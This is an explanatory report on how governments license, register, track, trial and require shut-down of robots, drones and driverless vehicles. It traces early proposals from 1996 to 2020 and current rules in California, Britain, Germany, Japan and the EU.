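# Licensing, Registration, Tracking and Shut-down Rules for Robots, Drones and Driverless Vehicles

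## The machines and the five duties placed on them

Robots, drones and driverless vehicles now share streets, shops and low airspace with people who have no say in how the machines behave. In response, governments may require a company to get a licence before running such a machine, enter it in a register, report where it is, test it under human supervision, and keep some means of stopping it. Lawmakers took most of these ideas from cars and aircraft, which had plates, tail numbers and licensed drivers long before driverless vehicles existed.

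This report covers autonomous physical agents, which are machines that sense, decide and act in the physical world with little or no moment-to-moment human control. Moe and Andrews's *Make Room for Robots* adopts a similar definition from the International Organization for Standardization, but that definition also requires the machine to act in a shared environment. The operator is the person or business that puts the machine to use, and need not be its manufacturer or owner.

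### Which machines count

Delivery drones, driverless taxis and humanoid robots that fetch stock in shops are regulated differently. A delivery drone flies low, often out of its pilot's sight, and in the United States a single national regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), governs its flights. A driverless taxi uses public roads and calls on a remote human when it cannot handle a situation. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether it may run in that state. A humanoid shop robot works on private premises within arm's reach of customers, and for the most part no regulator has taken responsibility for it. California had no comprehensive framework for the commercial use of humanoid robots, according to a San Mateo County resolution of August 2026 reported by KQED, and the county began writing its own permit.

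A rule that simply requires a machine to stop also affects the three types differently. A driverless taxi can stop at the kerb, but a drone that cuts its motors falls, and a two-legged robot that loses power may topple onto someone standing next to it.

The category excludes software agents, such as a chatbot that books flights, because they have no body to number or halt, even if they are highly autonomous. It also excludes fixed industrial robots, such as a welding arm bolted to a factory floor, because they have very little discretion. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) draw the same boundary in *Embodied AI*, where they describe embodied AI as the overlap between classical robots and agentic AI. They concede that the term is partly a marketing device to set recent machines apart from traditional robotics.

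Legal definitions of autonomy are looser. California's covers any vehicle at Level 3 or above on the scale published by SAE International, an engineering body. A Level 3 car drives itself, but a person must take over when the car signals. A Level 4 car needs no one to take over within the conditions it was designed for. European Union drone rules, as Perlo and colleagues describe them, distinguish autonomous drones, which navigate for themselves, from automatic drones, which follow a pre-planned route, and from drones that a pilot steers remotely. The duties apply even to the many registered drones that have little autonomy.

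Perlo and colleagues also surveyed American, British and EU law to see how well it already covers such machines. They found that it covers physical harm and misuse of data the most, and lost jobs and people's attachment to robots very little. They argue that cars are comparatively easy to regulate because they mostly stay on roads. For machines that will enter homes and schools, they found no adequate process to certify safety, few benchmarks, and unclear rules on monitoring after deployment. Their example of a contradiction in EU law is weak. The Machinery Regulation of 2023 requires safety data to be kept for a year and the AI Act requires at least six months, so a company that keeps the data for a year satisfies both.

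The survey's main remedy is to require certification before public use and legally bar robots from operating outside the settings named in the certificate. It suggests in half a sentence, without estimating the cost, that drone-style identification signals might help enforce the bar. Such a signal could reveal that a robot had left its permitted setting but couldn't prevent it from leaving. The survey acknowledges that market pressure might make manufacturers careful without more law, but predicts that competition will make them less careful. It leaves out China, though it predicts that China will probably write some of the most comprehensive rules. China's 2026 plans for robot identification codes partly support that forecast.

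### Licence

A licence is permission that someone must obtain before testing or operating; American rules usually call it a permit. Who must apply varies, and in California it is the manufacturer, which includes a company that fits self-driving technology to somebody else's car. The California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires the manufacturer to submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk. The manufacturer must also state the operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather, hours and other conditions in which the car can drive itself. The department adopted these rules on 28 April 2026, as Insurance Journal reported in *California Adopts Rules Allowing Testing And Deployment of Heavy-Duty AVs* (2026).

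The regulator sees the company's own account of its machine's limits before the machine operates in public, and can refuse a permit. While a permit is in force, the regulator can also reduce the fleet size, the operating hours or the operating area.

"Licensing a robot" can refer to any of several approvals. A design approval, or type approval, covers every unit built to the same model, while an operator's licence covers a business. Other approvals cover one machine or one place.

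| What the regulator approves | Example | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| A design | Outside assessors test machinery against EU safety requirements | Who will run it, and how well |
| An operator | The FAA certifies a drone delivery company | Where the company may fly |
| A single machine | The California DMV lists an individual test car on a permit | Whether the design is safe in general |
| A place of use | The FAA authorises deliveries in a specific operating area | Whether local zoning allows a drone hub there |

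A company can hold one approval and still be unable to operate without another. In its environmental papers on drone delivery, the FAA describes authorisation for a specific operating area as the approval that ultimately enables flights. An operator that has a certificate but no authorised area therefore cannot start deliveries.

### Per-unit registration

Registration links each machine, by a unique number, to a responsible person or company. The owner usually registers before first use, but the record is mainly useful after something has gone wrong, when an investigator has the number and needs to find out who is responsible. For test cars, the manufacturer supplies the details. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* requires the vehicle identification number, the licence plate and the version of the self-driving software for every car.

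A regulator can use a register to find out how many machines there are and who is responsible for each, but not whether they are safe or where they are. The identification code only links a machine to its record. If a robot's owner never registered it, the regulator can at best trace the code to the factory.

### Location tracking

Location tracking requires a machine in use to report its position automatically, either by radio to anyone nearby or over a network to a database. Its most developed form is Remote ID, under which a drone in flight transmits its identity, its position, and the position of its controller or take-off point. The American rule appears in *Operating Requirement* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. It requires the person flying the drone to keep the broadcast running from take-off to shutdown, and to land as soon as practicable if it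 fails.

US regulations require Remote ID only for drones that are subject to registration, although Perlo and colleagues write that all drones need it. Pilots may fly without the equipment inside FAA-recognised areas if they keep the drone in sight, and the FAA can exempt aeronautical research.

In California, by contrast, a driverless taxi must have a link that sends its location and status to the company's remote staff, but the state gets no live feed. Each quarter, the state receives a report of cars that stopped in a traffic lane and needed a human to move them, with coordinates and vehicle numbers. It does not require those two details for privately owned cars in non-commercial use.

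### Supervised trial

A supervised trial lets a company test a machine after laboratory work and before ordinary use, but only under limits such as a trained human at hand, a fixed area, a cap on the number of machines or a duty to report. The trial usually needs its own licence. It gives the regulator evidence of how the machine behaves, while an application contains mostly promises.

California's version has stages. A light vehicle must cover 50,000 miles in self-driving mode with a test driver in the seat before its manufacturer can apply to test with the seat empty. The manufacturer must identify each test driver to the department and certify the driver's record and training. It may not charge members of the public for rides. Inside Global Tech, a law-firm blog, reports a total of 100,000 miles or more before driverless commercial service. Mileage is a crude measure because testers learn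 less from quiet miles than from difficult ones. The rules partly address this by requiring tests throughout the intended operating conditions and reports of collisions and certain braking events.

"Human supervisor" can mean several things. A test driver can brake immediately. California's remote driver steers and brakes from elsewhere, while its remote assistant only advises the car or tells it to seek a safe stop. In San Mateo's original proposal, the supervisor is a trained person on the shop floor, who may not be able to overpower a humanoid robot.

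### Shut-down duty

A shut-down duty is a legal duty to be able to stop a machine, or to stop using it, in an emergency or after harm. It covers three separate things.

One type of shut-down is a control on the machine itself that anyone within reach can use. The San Mateo proposal called for emergency kill switches, as the Palo Alto Daily Post reported in *County supervisor wants to regulate humanoid robots* (2026). Another is a remote stop, which depends on a working connection and a person to operate it. Since 1 July 2026, California has required companies that deploy light driverless cars at Level 4 or 5 to have remote staff who can immobilise them. The companies must also direct their fleets out of an area within two minutes of a message from an emergency official.

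The third is an order to cease operating. The regulator withdraws permission, and the company must keep the affected cars from driving themselves on public streets. California normally gives 30 days' notice of a suspension but can act immediately if there is an imminent hazard. An immediate order stays in force even if the company requests a hearing. Such an order can suspend a whole fleet for months, but it cannot stop a robot that is about to hit somebody.

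Driverless cars also stop themselves. California defines the minimal risk condition as a stable, stopped state that a vehicle reaches when it cannot or should not continue its trip. A car stranded in a live traffic lane may have stopped exactly as designed and still appear in the state's reports as an immobilisation.

### Plates, tail numbers and driving licences

The basic pattern comes from cars, which have a permanent vehicle number, a visible plate that leads to the registered owner, and a licensed driver. These requirements came after the first cars. Moe and Andrews note that early twentieth-century streets had no driver's licences, stop signs or lane markings, and that cities took decades to work out the rules. San Mateo's permit, by contrast, regulates humanoids before they are common. The economic merits of regulating this early are disputed.

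Tail numbers come from aviation, as do separate approvals for the aircraft type and the airline. The current American marking rules, in eCFR's *Identification and Registration Marking*, date from 1964. FAA (2015) judged the paper-based aircraft register too onerous for owners of small drones and for the agency itself, and created a simpler process for those owners.

Remote ID, often called a digital licence plate, reveals more than a car's plate does. A drone's broadcast reaches people who have not seen the drone and includes the pilot's location.

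The driving licence is the hardest to apply to driverless vehicles. It is based on a test of one person, whose skill then changes slowly, whereas a software update can replace the driver in every car of a fleet overnight. California requires fresh approval for a deployed fleet when the company adds a vehicle model or a new area, or raises top speed by more than 15 miles per hour. New software alone is not on that list. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 puts a company, the authorised self-driving entity, in the place of the missing driver. This settles who is responsible, but it does less about the danger Moe and Andrews see in fleets that run the same software and so can fail all at once, a risk that did not arise when each licence covered a single driver.

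### One delivery drone, from factory to scrap

An American delivery drone is subject to all five duties, though they don't apply in a neat sequence. The manufacturer assigns a serial number at the factory, and this number must appear on an FAA-accepted declaration that the Remote ID equipment complies with the rules. The buyer then registers the aircraft, and the registration certificate must include the serial number. The registration links the serial number in the drone's broadcast to the buyer's name.

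The operator needs its own licence. FAA's *Package Delivery by Drone (Part 135)* describes a five-phase certification that every applicant must complete, whatever its size. A small company can seek a Basic certificate, which allows at most five pilots and five aircraft. It also needs an exemption or waiver to fly beyond the pilot's sight, approval for its delivery area, and a hub site that meets local zoning rules. Few companies held a standard certificate by January 2023, when Causey Aviation Unmanned received the fifth, according to FAA's *Operations of Unmanned Aircraft Systems Deliveries*.

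In the supervised stage, people along the route may have to watch the sky for other aircraft. Zipline, a drone delivery company, later won permission to fly without these observers, partly because of its safety record (Flying, *Zipline Drone Delivery Secures Latest BVLOS Approval in Wave of FAA Exemptions*). Part 108, a general rule for flights beyond the pilot's sight, was still under federal review on 3 December 2026 (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*).

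The drone broadcasts its identity and position on each delivery. If the signal drops out, the duty to land falls on "the person manipulating the flight controls", which is an awkward description when software is flying the drone. The trigger is also odd for a shut-down duty, because the drone must land when nobody can identify it, even if it is flying normally.

Under FAA's *Registration and Marking Requirements for Small Unmanned Aircraft*, the registration certificate of a drone on the small-drone register stops being effective once the aircraft is "totally destroyed or scrapped". The operator's own certificate remains in effect, but a replacement drone needs its own registration.

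## Early proposals for robot registers and a robotics agency, 1996 to 2018

Before any government had a general rule for robots, lawyers, research funders and politicians proposed ways of registering autonomous machines or holding someone responsible for them. The proposals can be compared by which machines they cover, who would keep the register, and what happens to a machine that is not in it. The last point matters because a register that operators can ignore without penalty will mostly list those willing to register.

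### An insured registry for software agents

In *Liability for Distributed Artificial Intelligences*, Karnow (1996) proposed the earliest design, a "Turing Registry" for intelligent agents, which are software programs that make decisions inside other people's computer systems without asking first. These programs have no body, but Karnow, a San Francisco technology lawyer, expected them to control physical things such as aircraft and power grids.

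Karnow wanted to solve a problem of legal causation. Courts usually award damages against someone whose conduct was the proximate cause of an injury, which roughly means a cause direct and foreseeable enough to carry blame. Karnow argued that this test would fail once many programs written by different people interacted across a network and produced a result that none of the programmers had foreseen. In his example, a program called Alef might divert an aircraft into a mountain, and no court could identify the code or the person responsible.

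Under Karnow's scheme, a developer submits an agent for certification. The registry examines how likely the agent is to stray outside its task, whether it carries a virus, how it responds to remote instructions and how quickly it cancels itself after entering another network. It then sets a premium, which rises with the agent's intelligence because he assumed that more intelligent agents were riskier. Once the developer has paid, the registry inserts an encrypted certificate into the agent. Airlines, hotels and other hosts admit only agents that carry a certificate. If a certified agent is involved in an accident, the registry compensates the victim regardless of who was at fault.

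Some of the certification questions in Karnow's proposal concern control, so a developer would presumably pay less to certify an agent that stops promptly. Later laws made stopping mandatory instead of giving developers a financial incentive for it.

Karnow wrote of competing registries rather than a government one, and thought that insurers, software testers and electronic security firms could supply the expertise. He expected the system to police itself because hosts would refuse uncertified agents, and he proposed no penalty for leaving an agent uncertified.

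Karnow also saw how the registry might fail. If Alef took over a power supply and blacked out a neighbourhood, the residents might have no claim, because they had never hosted a certified agent. Programs also copy and rewrite themselves, so the registry might not recognise next year an agent it certified today. In response, Karnow proposed putting the certificate on the messages that programs exchange and having hosts reject any message without it.

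These difficulties are almost reversed for robots. A robot has a body that can carry a number, but nothing controls its entry to a street. A pedestrian cannot turn away an uncertified delivery robot the way a hotel's computer can reject an uncertified program, so a register of street robots needs police or inspectors to enforce it.

Five principles for robots were first developed in 2010 under the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a British public funder of research. As Robohub's *Why we need a robot registry* (2020) paraphrases them, humans rather than robots are the responsible agents, and it should be possible to find out who is responsible for any robot. The principles have the widest coverage of the early proposals. However, they include no register, no keeper and no consequence for anonymous machines, so a manufacturer could arguably comply by printing the owner's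 name on the casing.

### A commission that would advise first

*The Case for a Federal Robotics Commission*, a 2014 Brookings paper by University of Washington law professor Ryan Calo, started from regulators' lack of technical knowledge. Calo described how the US road safety agency investigated reports that Toyota cars were accelerating on their own. The agency could not separate the role of the cars' software from that of their mechanical parts, so it asked NASA for help. NASA's engineers cleared the software in February 2011, but Calo doubted that regulators could keep relying on them.

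Calo also cited Nevada, which passed the first driverless car law in 2011 and defined an autonomous vehicle so broadly that ordinary cars with automatic crash avoidance would have faced heavy obligations. The state had to repeal the law and write a new definition. In another of his examples, the FAA, whose expertise is in safety, at first avoided the privacy questions that drones raised. He also reported that some critics thought the Food and Drug Administration had approved surgical robots too readily by treating them like keyhole surgery. When such a robot glitches, the team has to switch to operating by hand, and the patient stays under anaesthetic for longer.

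Calo argued that these agencies were meeting related problems separately and learning little from one another. He proposed a small body of engineers and lawyers that would fund basic research, advise other agencies, legislators and courts, and bring together industry, government and academics. It would keep no register, and it would not make rules, "at least not in any initial incarnation". Its scope would be wide, including trading algorithms and radios that choose their own frequency. Nevada's mistake shows how the body might still have helped with registration, since any register needs a workable definition of what belongs in it.

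Adam Thierer, a policy analyst who favours light regulation, replied in Technology Liberation Front's *Problems with Precautionary Principle-Minded Tech Regulation* (2014). He was also answering John Frank Weaver, the main target of his best-known argument, who had written in Slate that lawmakers should legislate on artificial intelligence "early and often". Thierer objected that rules written before any harm has occurred rely on predictions, adapt slowly and keep useful machines off the market. He added that if robots do develop faster than legislators can act, legislators can get ahead of them only by halting development.

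This does not fit Calo well, because he had rejected a default rule against robots and thought a general enforcement regime would be a mistake so early on. Thierer argued against him that advisory agencies tend to acquire powers, and that large companies come to control the agencies that oversee them. His examples were the Federal Communications Commission, which he accused of shielding broadcasters from competition, and the Civil Aeronautics Board, which helped airlines run a cartel until Congress abolished the board. He also pointed out that the United States had taken the lead in computing and the internet without a dedicated agency for either. He preferred to let courts adapt product liability law, though he accepted that some preventive rules might be needed.

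Calo's own text supports the worry that the agency's powers would grow, since he wanted "the kernel of an agency" that could later regulate robotics in earnest. Reason's *Regulatory Robophobia* raised the same objection. MIT Technology Review's *Don't let regulators ruin AI* later defended the patchwork that Calo disliked, arguing that specialised regulators can apply only policies within their own field. That limit does restrain overreach, but it would not have helped the road safety agency with Toyota's software.

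The internet comparison is less convincing. Calo had already pointed out that American law is lenient about software failures partly because they rarely injure anyone. A user whose word processor destroys a document generally cannot sue, but the maker of a machine that breaks someone's leg does not have that protection. Thierer replied that cyberattacks could be just as damaging as robots. If so, that is a reason to have expertise in both.

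Thierer's preferred remedy also requires an identifiable defendant. Someone knocked down by a delivery robot must find out who made or operated it before making a claim, and a register would help. His objection therefore applies more strongly to licences than to registration. In Technology Liberation Front's *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), he restated it as a case against "permissioned innovation", but a plain register, unlike a licence, does not make anyone wait for a regulator to judge the machine safe.

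### The European Parliament's resolution

The European Parliament made the most detailed of the early proposals on 16 February 2017, when it formally asked the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, to propose civil law rules on robotics (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2017). The request was not binding, and EU Reporter's *Robots and artificial intelligence* (2017) explained that the Commission could decline it if it gave reasons. EU Reporter put the vote at 396 to 123 with 85 abstentions, while the European Parliament's online summary, *Civil law rules on robotics*, gives 451 to 138 with 20 abstentions.

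The European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) called for an EU-wide register of "advanced robots", but only "where relevant and necessary for specific categories", and left the Commission to decide which categories. Its working definition of a smart robot required some physical body, autonomy gained through sensors or data exchange, and behaviour that adapts to the surroundings. The main text made learning from experience optional, but the annex listed it without that qualification. Under the annex's definition, a delivery robot that follows fixed programming might not count as a smart robot.

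Members thought a new EU agency for robotics and artificial intelligence might manage the register, if the Commission chose to create the agency. Much like Calo, they wanted such an agency to supply technical, ethical and regulatory expertise.

The register had two purposes, traceability and compensation, which call for different information. A number and a responsible person may be enough for traceability. One option that members asked the Commission to study for compensation was an individual registration number linking each robot to a compensation fund. Anyone dealing with the robot could then look up who had paid into the fund and the limits of the fund's liability for property damage. Such a register would need updating whenever the financial arrangements changed, which is more work than keeping a list of owners.

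Compulsory insurance was modelled on car insurance, with a fund to pay victims where no cover existed. Members noted that car insurance covers human acts and failures, whereas robot insurance would have to cover everyone in the chain, from manufacturer to user. The annex favoured making producers insure the robots they built, while the main text mentioned producers or owners. The difference is important for small operators because a producer can spread the premium over every unit it sells, but a café with one robot would have to find its own policy.

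Like Karnow, members wanted victims paid even where fault was hard to establish, but they did not go as far as he did. They put two approaches to the Commission. One was strict liability, which still requires proof that the robot's harmful functioning caused the damage. The other would place responsibility on whoever was best able to reduce the risk.

The "licences" in the annex are model lists of good conduct. Unlike ordinary licences, nobody applies for them and no authority can withdraw them. Under them, designers should build in privacy protection, make it possible to reconstruct a robot's decisions, and obtain a favourable opinion from a research ethics committee before testing in a real environment. Users may not turn a robot into a weapon or collect personal information without explicit consent.

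Under the designers' list, robots should have "obvious opt-out mechanisms (kill switches)" consistent with "reasonable design objectives". The list does not specify who may use the switch, whether it must work remotely or what state it should leave the robot in. The condition about design objectives arguably allows designers to leave the switch out.

To help small companies, members wanted testing, certification and market approval to be needed in only one member state, and they stressed support for small robotics firms and for firms that use robots. They set no size below which an operator would be exempt from registration or insurance. They also proposed no fine, sales ban or other consequence for a robot that should have been registered but was not.

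### Who objected, and what the Commission took up

EUnited Robotics, a European industry association, objected to the package. In a statement published by The Robot Report, it warned that compulsory insurance, a compensation fund and a complicated registration system would bring "huge costs and enormous bureaucracy" for small and medium-sized firms making and using robots. The association had an obvious interest in the outcome, and nobody could have estimated the cost of a register whose categories and required details were still undecided. Its concern about small firms is still fair, since registering one robot takes about as long as registering a whole fleet under a single entry.

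EUnited also opposed a future legal status of "electronic person" for the most sophisticated robots, an idea that drew much of the attention. It expected no robot in the next ten to fifteen years to be so autonomous that its designers, makers or operators could not be held accountable. Parliament had only asked the Commission to consider this status in the long run, and had accepted in the same resolution that responsibility had to lie with a human for the time being. Insurance Journal (2017) reported that members had also voted down a tax on robot owners to support displaced workers, to the industry's relief.

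The Commission took up the proposals closest to existing law. On 16 May 2017 it announced initiatives that National Law Review summarised as work on product liability and product safety, certification and insurance schemes for autonomous cars, and research funding. The summary included neither a general robot register nor a robotics agency. A Commission staff paper also took up Parliament's call for updated liability rules.

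Mady Delvaux, the Luxembourg member who had steered the resolution through Parliament, was frustrated by the lack of a regulatory proposal more than a year after her report. She told EUobserver that she had expected one "at least on something" (*Robotics MEP angry at lack of Commission response on AI*).

The EU eventually adopted the Machinery Regulation in 2023, but it becomes fully applicable only in 2027. Mahler (2024), in *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework*, describes it as a limited and conservative part of the response to Parliament's call. It covers the safety of machines as products, not who is responsible for each machine.

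### Licence plates for robots in public

The idea of a register returned in November 2020, this time from within the industry. Andra Keay of Silicon Valley Robotics, an American industry association, suggested a way to apply the British principle about finding the responsible person. Under her proposal, set out in Robohub, robots in public spaces would carry a licence plate identifying the machine and the organisation responsible for it, backed by a database of owners and operators. She also proposed other measures, including independent ethics boards and ombudspeople to deal with the public's concerns. Her association was preparing the suggestions for the incoming White House administration.

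Keay's version is much narrower than Parliament's. It leaves out robots in homes and factories, and it doesn't tie the number to an insurance policy or a fund. These omissions remove much of what EUnited had complained about.

She did not say who would keep the database and suggested only that her measures could work at regional, national or global level. It is also unclear whether any passer-by could look up an owner or only the police could, which would affect the privacy of a person who owns a single robot. She did not propose a consequence for running a robot without a plate. The FAA had already settled such questions for small drones, whose owners it began registering in 2015.

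## Supervised trials and operating licences for driverless vehicles and delivery robots, 2003 onwards

In November 2003 the Japanese government approved a special zone in Fukuoka Prefecture where researchers could test robots on public streets. Japanese traffic law had no category for a two-legged robot on a pavement, so a laboratory needed police permission for an unusual use of the road. The zone made that permission easier to get.

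In Japan's special zones, each local exception was an experiment that ministries could extend to the whole country if it caused no trouble. After trials of delivery robots, Japan adopted a national rule that since April 2023 has allowed small remotely operated robots to use pavements anywhere in the country at up to 6 km/h. The operator notifies the prefecture's public safety commission instead of applying for a permit.

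Researchers wanted to use real streets because simulations are a poor substitute. Perlo and colleagues describe a "reality gap", the persistent difficulty of getting models trained in simulation to act as intended in the physical world.

Nevada required a licence to test self-driving cars on its roads under regulations that took effect in March 2012. To qualify, a company had to show 10,000 miles of earlier self-driving, and two people had to ride in the car during tests. Google received the first licence that May, for a converted Toyota Prius with a red plate.

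California followed in 2014. Autoblog (2014) reported that companies had to register every test car and driver with the state, put the drivers through defensive driving training and carry $5 million of insurance. A one-year permit for ten cars and twenty drivers cost $150.

In December 2016 Uber put self-driving cars on San Francisco's streets without California's testing permit, arguing that they needed constant human attention and so fell outside the legal definition of an autonomous vehicle. The DMV enforced the permit requirement through the ordinary vehicle register, revoking the registrations of 16 cars. Uber then moved its tests to Arizona, which required no such permit.

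### California's three permits

California added rules for driverless testing and public use in 2018, then rewrote the whole scheme in April 2026. Some of the new provisions took effect immediately and others over the following months, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). A company that wants to run driverless cars must now get three permits, one after another.

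The first covers testing with a safety driver. Before using public roads, the manufacturer must test its cars in controlled conditions that resemble each setting where it plans to drive them. It then applies with a description of its safety case and proof that it can pay $5 million in damages, the same sum as in 2014. The proof can be an insurance policy, a surety bond or a certificate of self-insurance. The department has ten business days to check that the application is complete, but no deadline for assessing its contents.

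California DMV rules restrict who may sit behind the wheel of a test vehicle. A test driver must have held a licence for the previous three years, with no more than one violation point and no at-fault crash that injured or killed anyone. A conviction for driving under the influence in the previous ten years disqualifies the applicant. The company must teach its drivers what the system can and cannot do, have an experienced driver instruct them behind the wheel, and give them practice in recovering from dangerous situations. It must also match each driver's experience to the maturity of the software. A state service notifies employers of changes in a driver's record, and the company must immediately remove anyone who no longer qualifies.

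The second permit allows tests with no one in the driver's seat. Before applying, an applicant must complete 50,000 miles with a test driver for a light vehicle, 10,000 for a low-speed vehicle or 500,000 for a heavy truck. Up to 400,000 of the truck miles may come from other states. The applicant must also submit a year's record of system failures, collisions and hard braking.

At this stage the car must be capable of Level 4 or 5 driving. The company must continuously monitor the car's condition and communication link, and explain what the car will do if the link fails. It must also publish a plan for police and firefighters that describes how to approach the car, disconnect its power and move it out of traffic.

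The manufacturer must send local authorities a notice listing the roads it will use, the start date, the hours and the number of cars. The DMV rules give the authorities no power to refuse permission.

Deployment, which includes any paid service, needs the third permit. A company planning a driverless service must first complete a further 50,000 test miles with nobody in the driver's seat, according to Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Level 3 cars can skip driverless testing because they are designed to have a person in that seat. Manufacturers must certify that their cars cannot drive themselves outside the approved conditions and that they store sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before any collision.

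The 2026 text also changed the standard for approval. Previously the applicant had to satisfy the department that its vehicles were "safe to operate on public roads". Now the department considers whether the system poses an unreasonable risk of accident, death or injury. The new wording is more realistic, since no car is perfectly safe, but the California DMV rules set no numerical threshold for unreasonable risk.

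Test permits last two years. A deployment permit lasts until the company surrenders it or the department suspends or revokes it. To extend its service to a new area or new hours, a light-vehicle company needs at least 25,000 miles of testing and an updated safety case.

Robotaxi companies also need permission from the California Public Utilities Commission. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) notes that the new rules did not change the commission's separate requirements. Driverless trucks, which California had previously excluded, may use slow local roads only on a direct route between places such as depots and distribution centres. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* says the department defined "direct route" so that it could enforce this limit.

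### How California restricts or withdraws a permit

The department can suspend a test permit if the company lets its insurance lapse, breaks the rules, operates driverless vehicles outside the approved conditions, or fails to answer a request for information. It can also suspend a permit if it has any other good cause to find an unreasonable risk. It normally gives 15 days' notice, compared with 30 for a deployment permit.

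For deployed cars, the grounds for immediate suspension include misrepresenting safety information, which was an issue in the Cruise case of 2023, and an open federal recall of the self-driving system. A suspension based on a recall can cover only the recalled vehicles.

Since July 2026, police officers have also been able to issue a notice of noncompliance when they see a driverless car break a traffic law. The company must pass the notice to the department within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks it urgent. The regulation sets no fine, but the notice adds to the evidence the department can use to restrict or suspend the company's permit.

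The department can also act without stopping a whole fleet. It can cut the fleet's size, hours or area, bar the cars from some types of road, or order the company to put people back in them.

In November 2026 the department barred Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, from California's freeways. Three of its cars had driven into a construction zone on 5 November, according to LBC's *Transport Secretary discusses London trials of self-driving Waymo cars amid California ban*. Waymo then suspended all its freeway rides in the United States.

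Waymo had already recalled 3,900 cars in June over a software fault that could send them into closed freeway construction zones. The November incidents happened after the company had identified this danger and after its cars had passed every stage of California's licensing. Restricting the cars on one type of road was proportionate, but the restriction came only after repeated failures in traffic.

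### Britain: a company answers for the driving

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 separates responsibility for the driving from responsibility for the service. Under the full scheme, the government authorises vehicles that can drive themselves safely and legally, and an authorised company is responsible for how they drive. A person who sits ready to take over is generally immune from prosecution for the way the car drives itself. If nobody in the car is in charge, a licensed operator must oversee the journey.

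Most of this was not yet in force in December 2026. Jones Day's *Driverless Vehicles on British Roads* (2026) forecast that the Act would come fully into force from late 2027. But in June 2025 ministers brought commercial pilots forward by a year, and the part of the Act on automated passenger services took effect early, on 15 May 2026.

That part creates a permit for taxi-like and bus-like services. The permit lasts up to five years and is currently free. Digital Policy Alert's *Department for Transport published government response to consultation on automated passenger services* adds that any safety driver must hold a taxi or private hire licence during the pilot period.

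Simon Lightwood, the minister responsible, promised independent assessment, monitoring and enforcement when he announced the regulations in *Automated passenger services permitting scheme* (2026). According to Digital Policy Alert's *Part 5 (except sections 84 and 89(8)(b) and (10)) and section 93*, the section on civil sanctions for breaches of the scheme did not take effect with the rest, so enforcement was incomplete at the start. Until that section takes effect, the regulator can presumably enforce the scheme mainly by threatening action against an operator's permit.

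Local authorities have more power in Britain than in California. The government cannot issue a permit for a service in London unless Transport for London (TfL), the city's transport authority, consents. However, TfL has no say over testing and doesn't manage the service once it has consented. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) described consent as a single opportunity to influence a service and argued that the licensing power should move to TfL. TfL had promised guidance on how it would decide whether to consent, but had not said when it would publish it.

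The committee was also concerned about problems other than crashes, which a mileage requirement does not test for. Its members heard that hesitant cars could delay buses, that the vehicles on trial could not take wheelchairs, and that companies had no convincing plan for a passenger who was assaulted or fell ill. Eastern Eye's *Sadiq Khan warns of congestion and job losses* reported that London's mayor also wanted to be able to limit the number of robotaxis.

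Uber and the British firm Wayve were the first to carry paying passengers, and did so without the new permit. Their London service launched on 3 September 2026 in cars that TfL had licensed as ordinary private hire vehicles, so the law required a licensed driver in the seat, ready to intervene and legally responsible for the whole journey. Popa (2026), in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*, found that no operator had finished the first stage of the new process in London by 4 September.

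Others were preparing to remove the driver. The taxi app Freenow was testing about 24 cars from the Chinese company Baidu in the borough of Brent and hoped to run them without a driver as early as 2027. Waymo was also planning a public service for that year.

### Germany: vehicle, area and operator

Germany legislated earlier, with an Act on Autonomous Driving that took effect in July 2021 and a detailed ordinance that followed in 2022. The Federal Motor Transport Authority first issues an operating permit for the vehicle. A state-level authority then approves the area where it will run, so a vehicle approved for one town may not be approved for the next. Finally, the vehicle needs ordinary registration.

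The third part of the German scheme concerns the operator, whom the law calls the vehicle's keeper. The keeper must maintain the vehicle and provide "technical supervision", meaning a qualified person who can switch the vehicle off remotely and approve manoeuvres it proposes when stuck. This person need not watch the road continuously, so one supervisor could in principle look after several vehicles. California's remote assistant has a similar role.

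In late 2022 Bosch and Mercedes-Benz won an early approval under the law, for driverless parking in a garage at Stuttgart airport, a slow and closely controlled setting. Passenger projects on public roads relied on test permits and safety drivers. When the London Assembly committee reported in October 2026, no European city had a fully driverless passenger service. Germany had created a legal route to one more than five years earlier, so permission was evidently not the only obstacle.

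### Robots on the pavement

San Francisco wrote much tighter rules for delivery robots than California had for driverless cars. In December 2017 its Board of Supervisors limited the robots to testing under permit, with at most three per company and nine in the city at once. They could travel no faster than three miles per hour, and only in certain industrial districts. A human attendant had to stay within 30 feet.

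Unlike registration or insurance, an attendant could move a robot out of a wheelchair user's way. But requiring someone to walk beside the robot removed the reason for using it, since that person could carry the parcel. The requirement made sense for a trial, but no company could run a viable delivery business under it.

Several US states allowed delivery robots without requiring a trial stage. Virginia's 2017 law let them use pavements statewide if they had brakes and a marker with the owner's contact details and a unique number, and if the operator had at least $100,000 of liability insurance. Virginia limited the robots to 50 pounds, excluding cargo. Pennsylvania's 2020 law allowed 550 pounds, at up to 12 miles per hour in pedestrian areas.

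Under these state laws, an injured pedestrian can find out who is responsible and has some chance of compensation. Without a staged trial to observe, the state learns much less about how the robots behave. San Francisco's approach would have produced better evidence, but nine robots in industrial districts could show little about how crowds cope with hundreds of them.

In 2025, Coco and Serve Robotics were running delivery robots in Chicago under a city-supervised pilot. Late that year, a residents' petition asked the city to pause the pilot until it released safety and accessibility findings that residents had not seen.

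### The EU's sandboxes and real-world tests

The EU's AI Act of 2024 created a form of supervised trial called a regulatory sandbox. A company develops or tests an AI system under a plan agreed with a national authority, which gives advice and writes a report at the end. The company can use that report as evidence that its system complies with the law. If it follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith, it faces no administrative fines under the Act, but it must still compensate anyone it harms.

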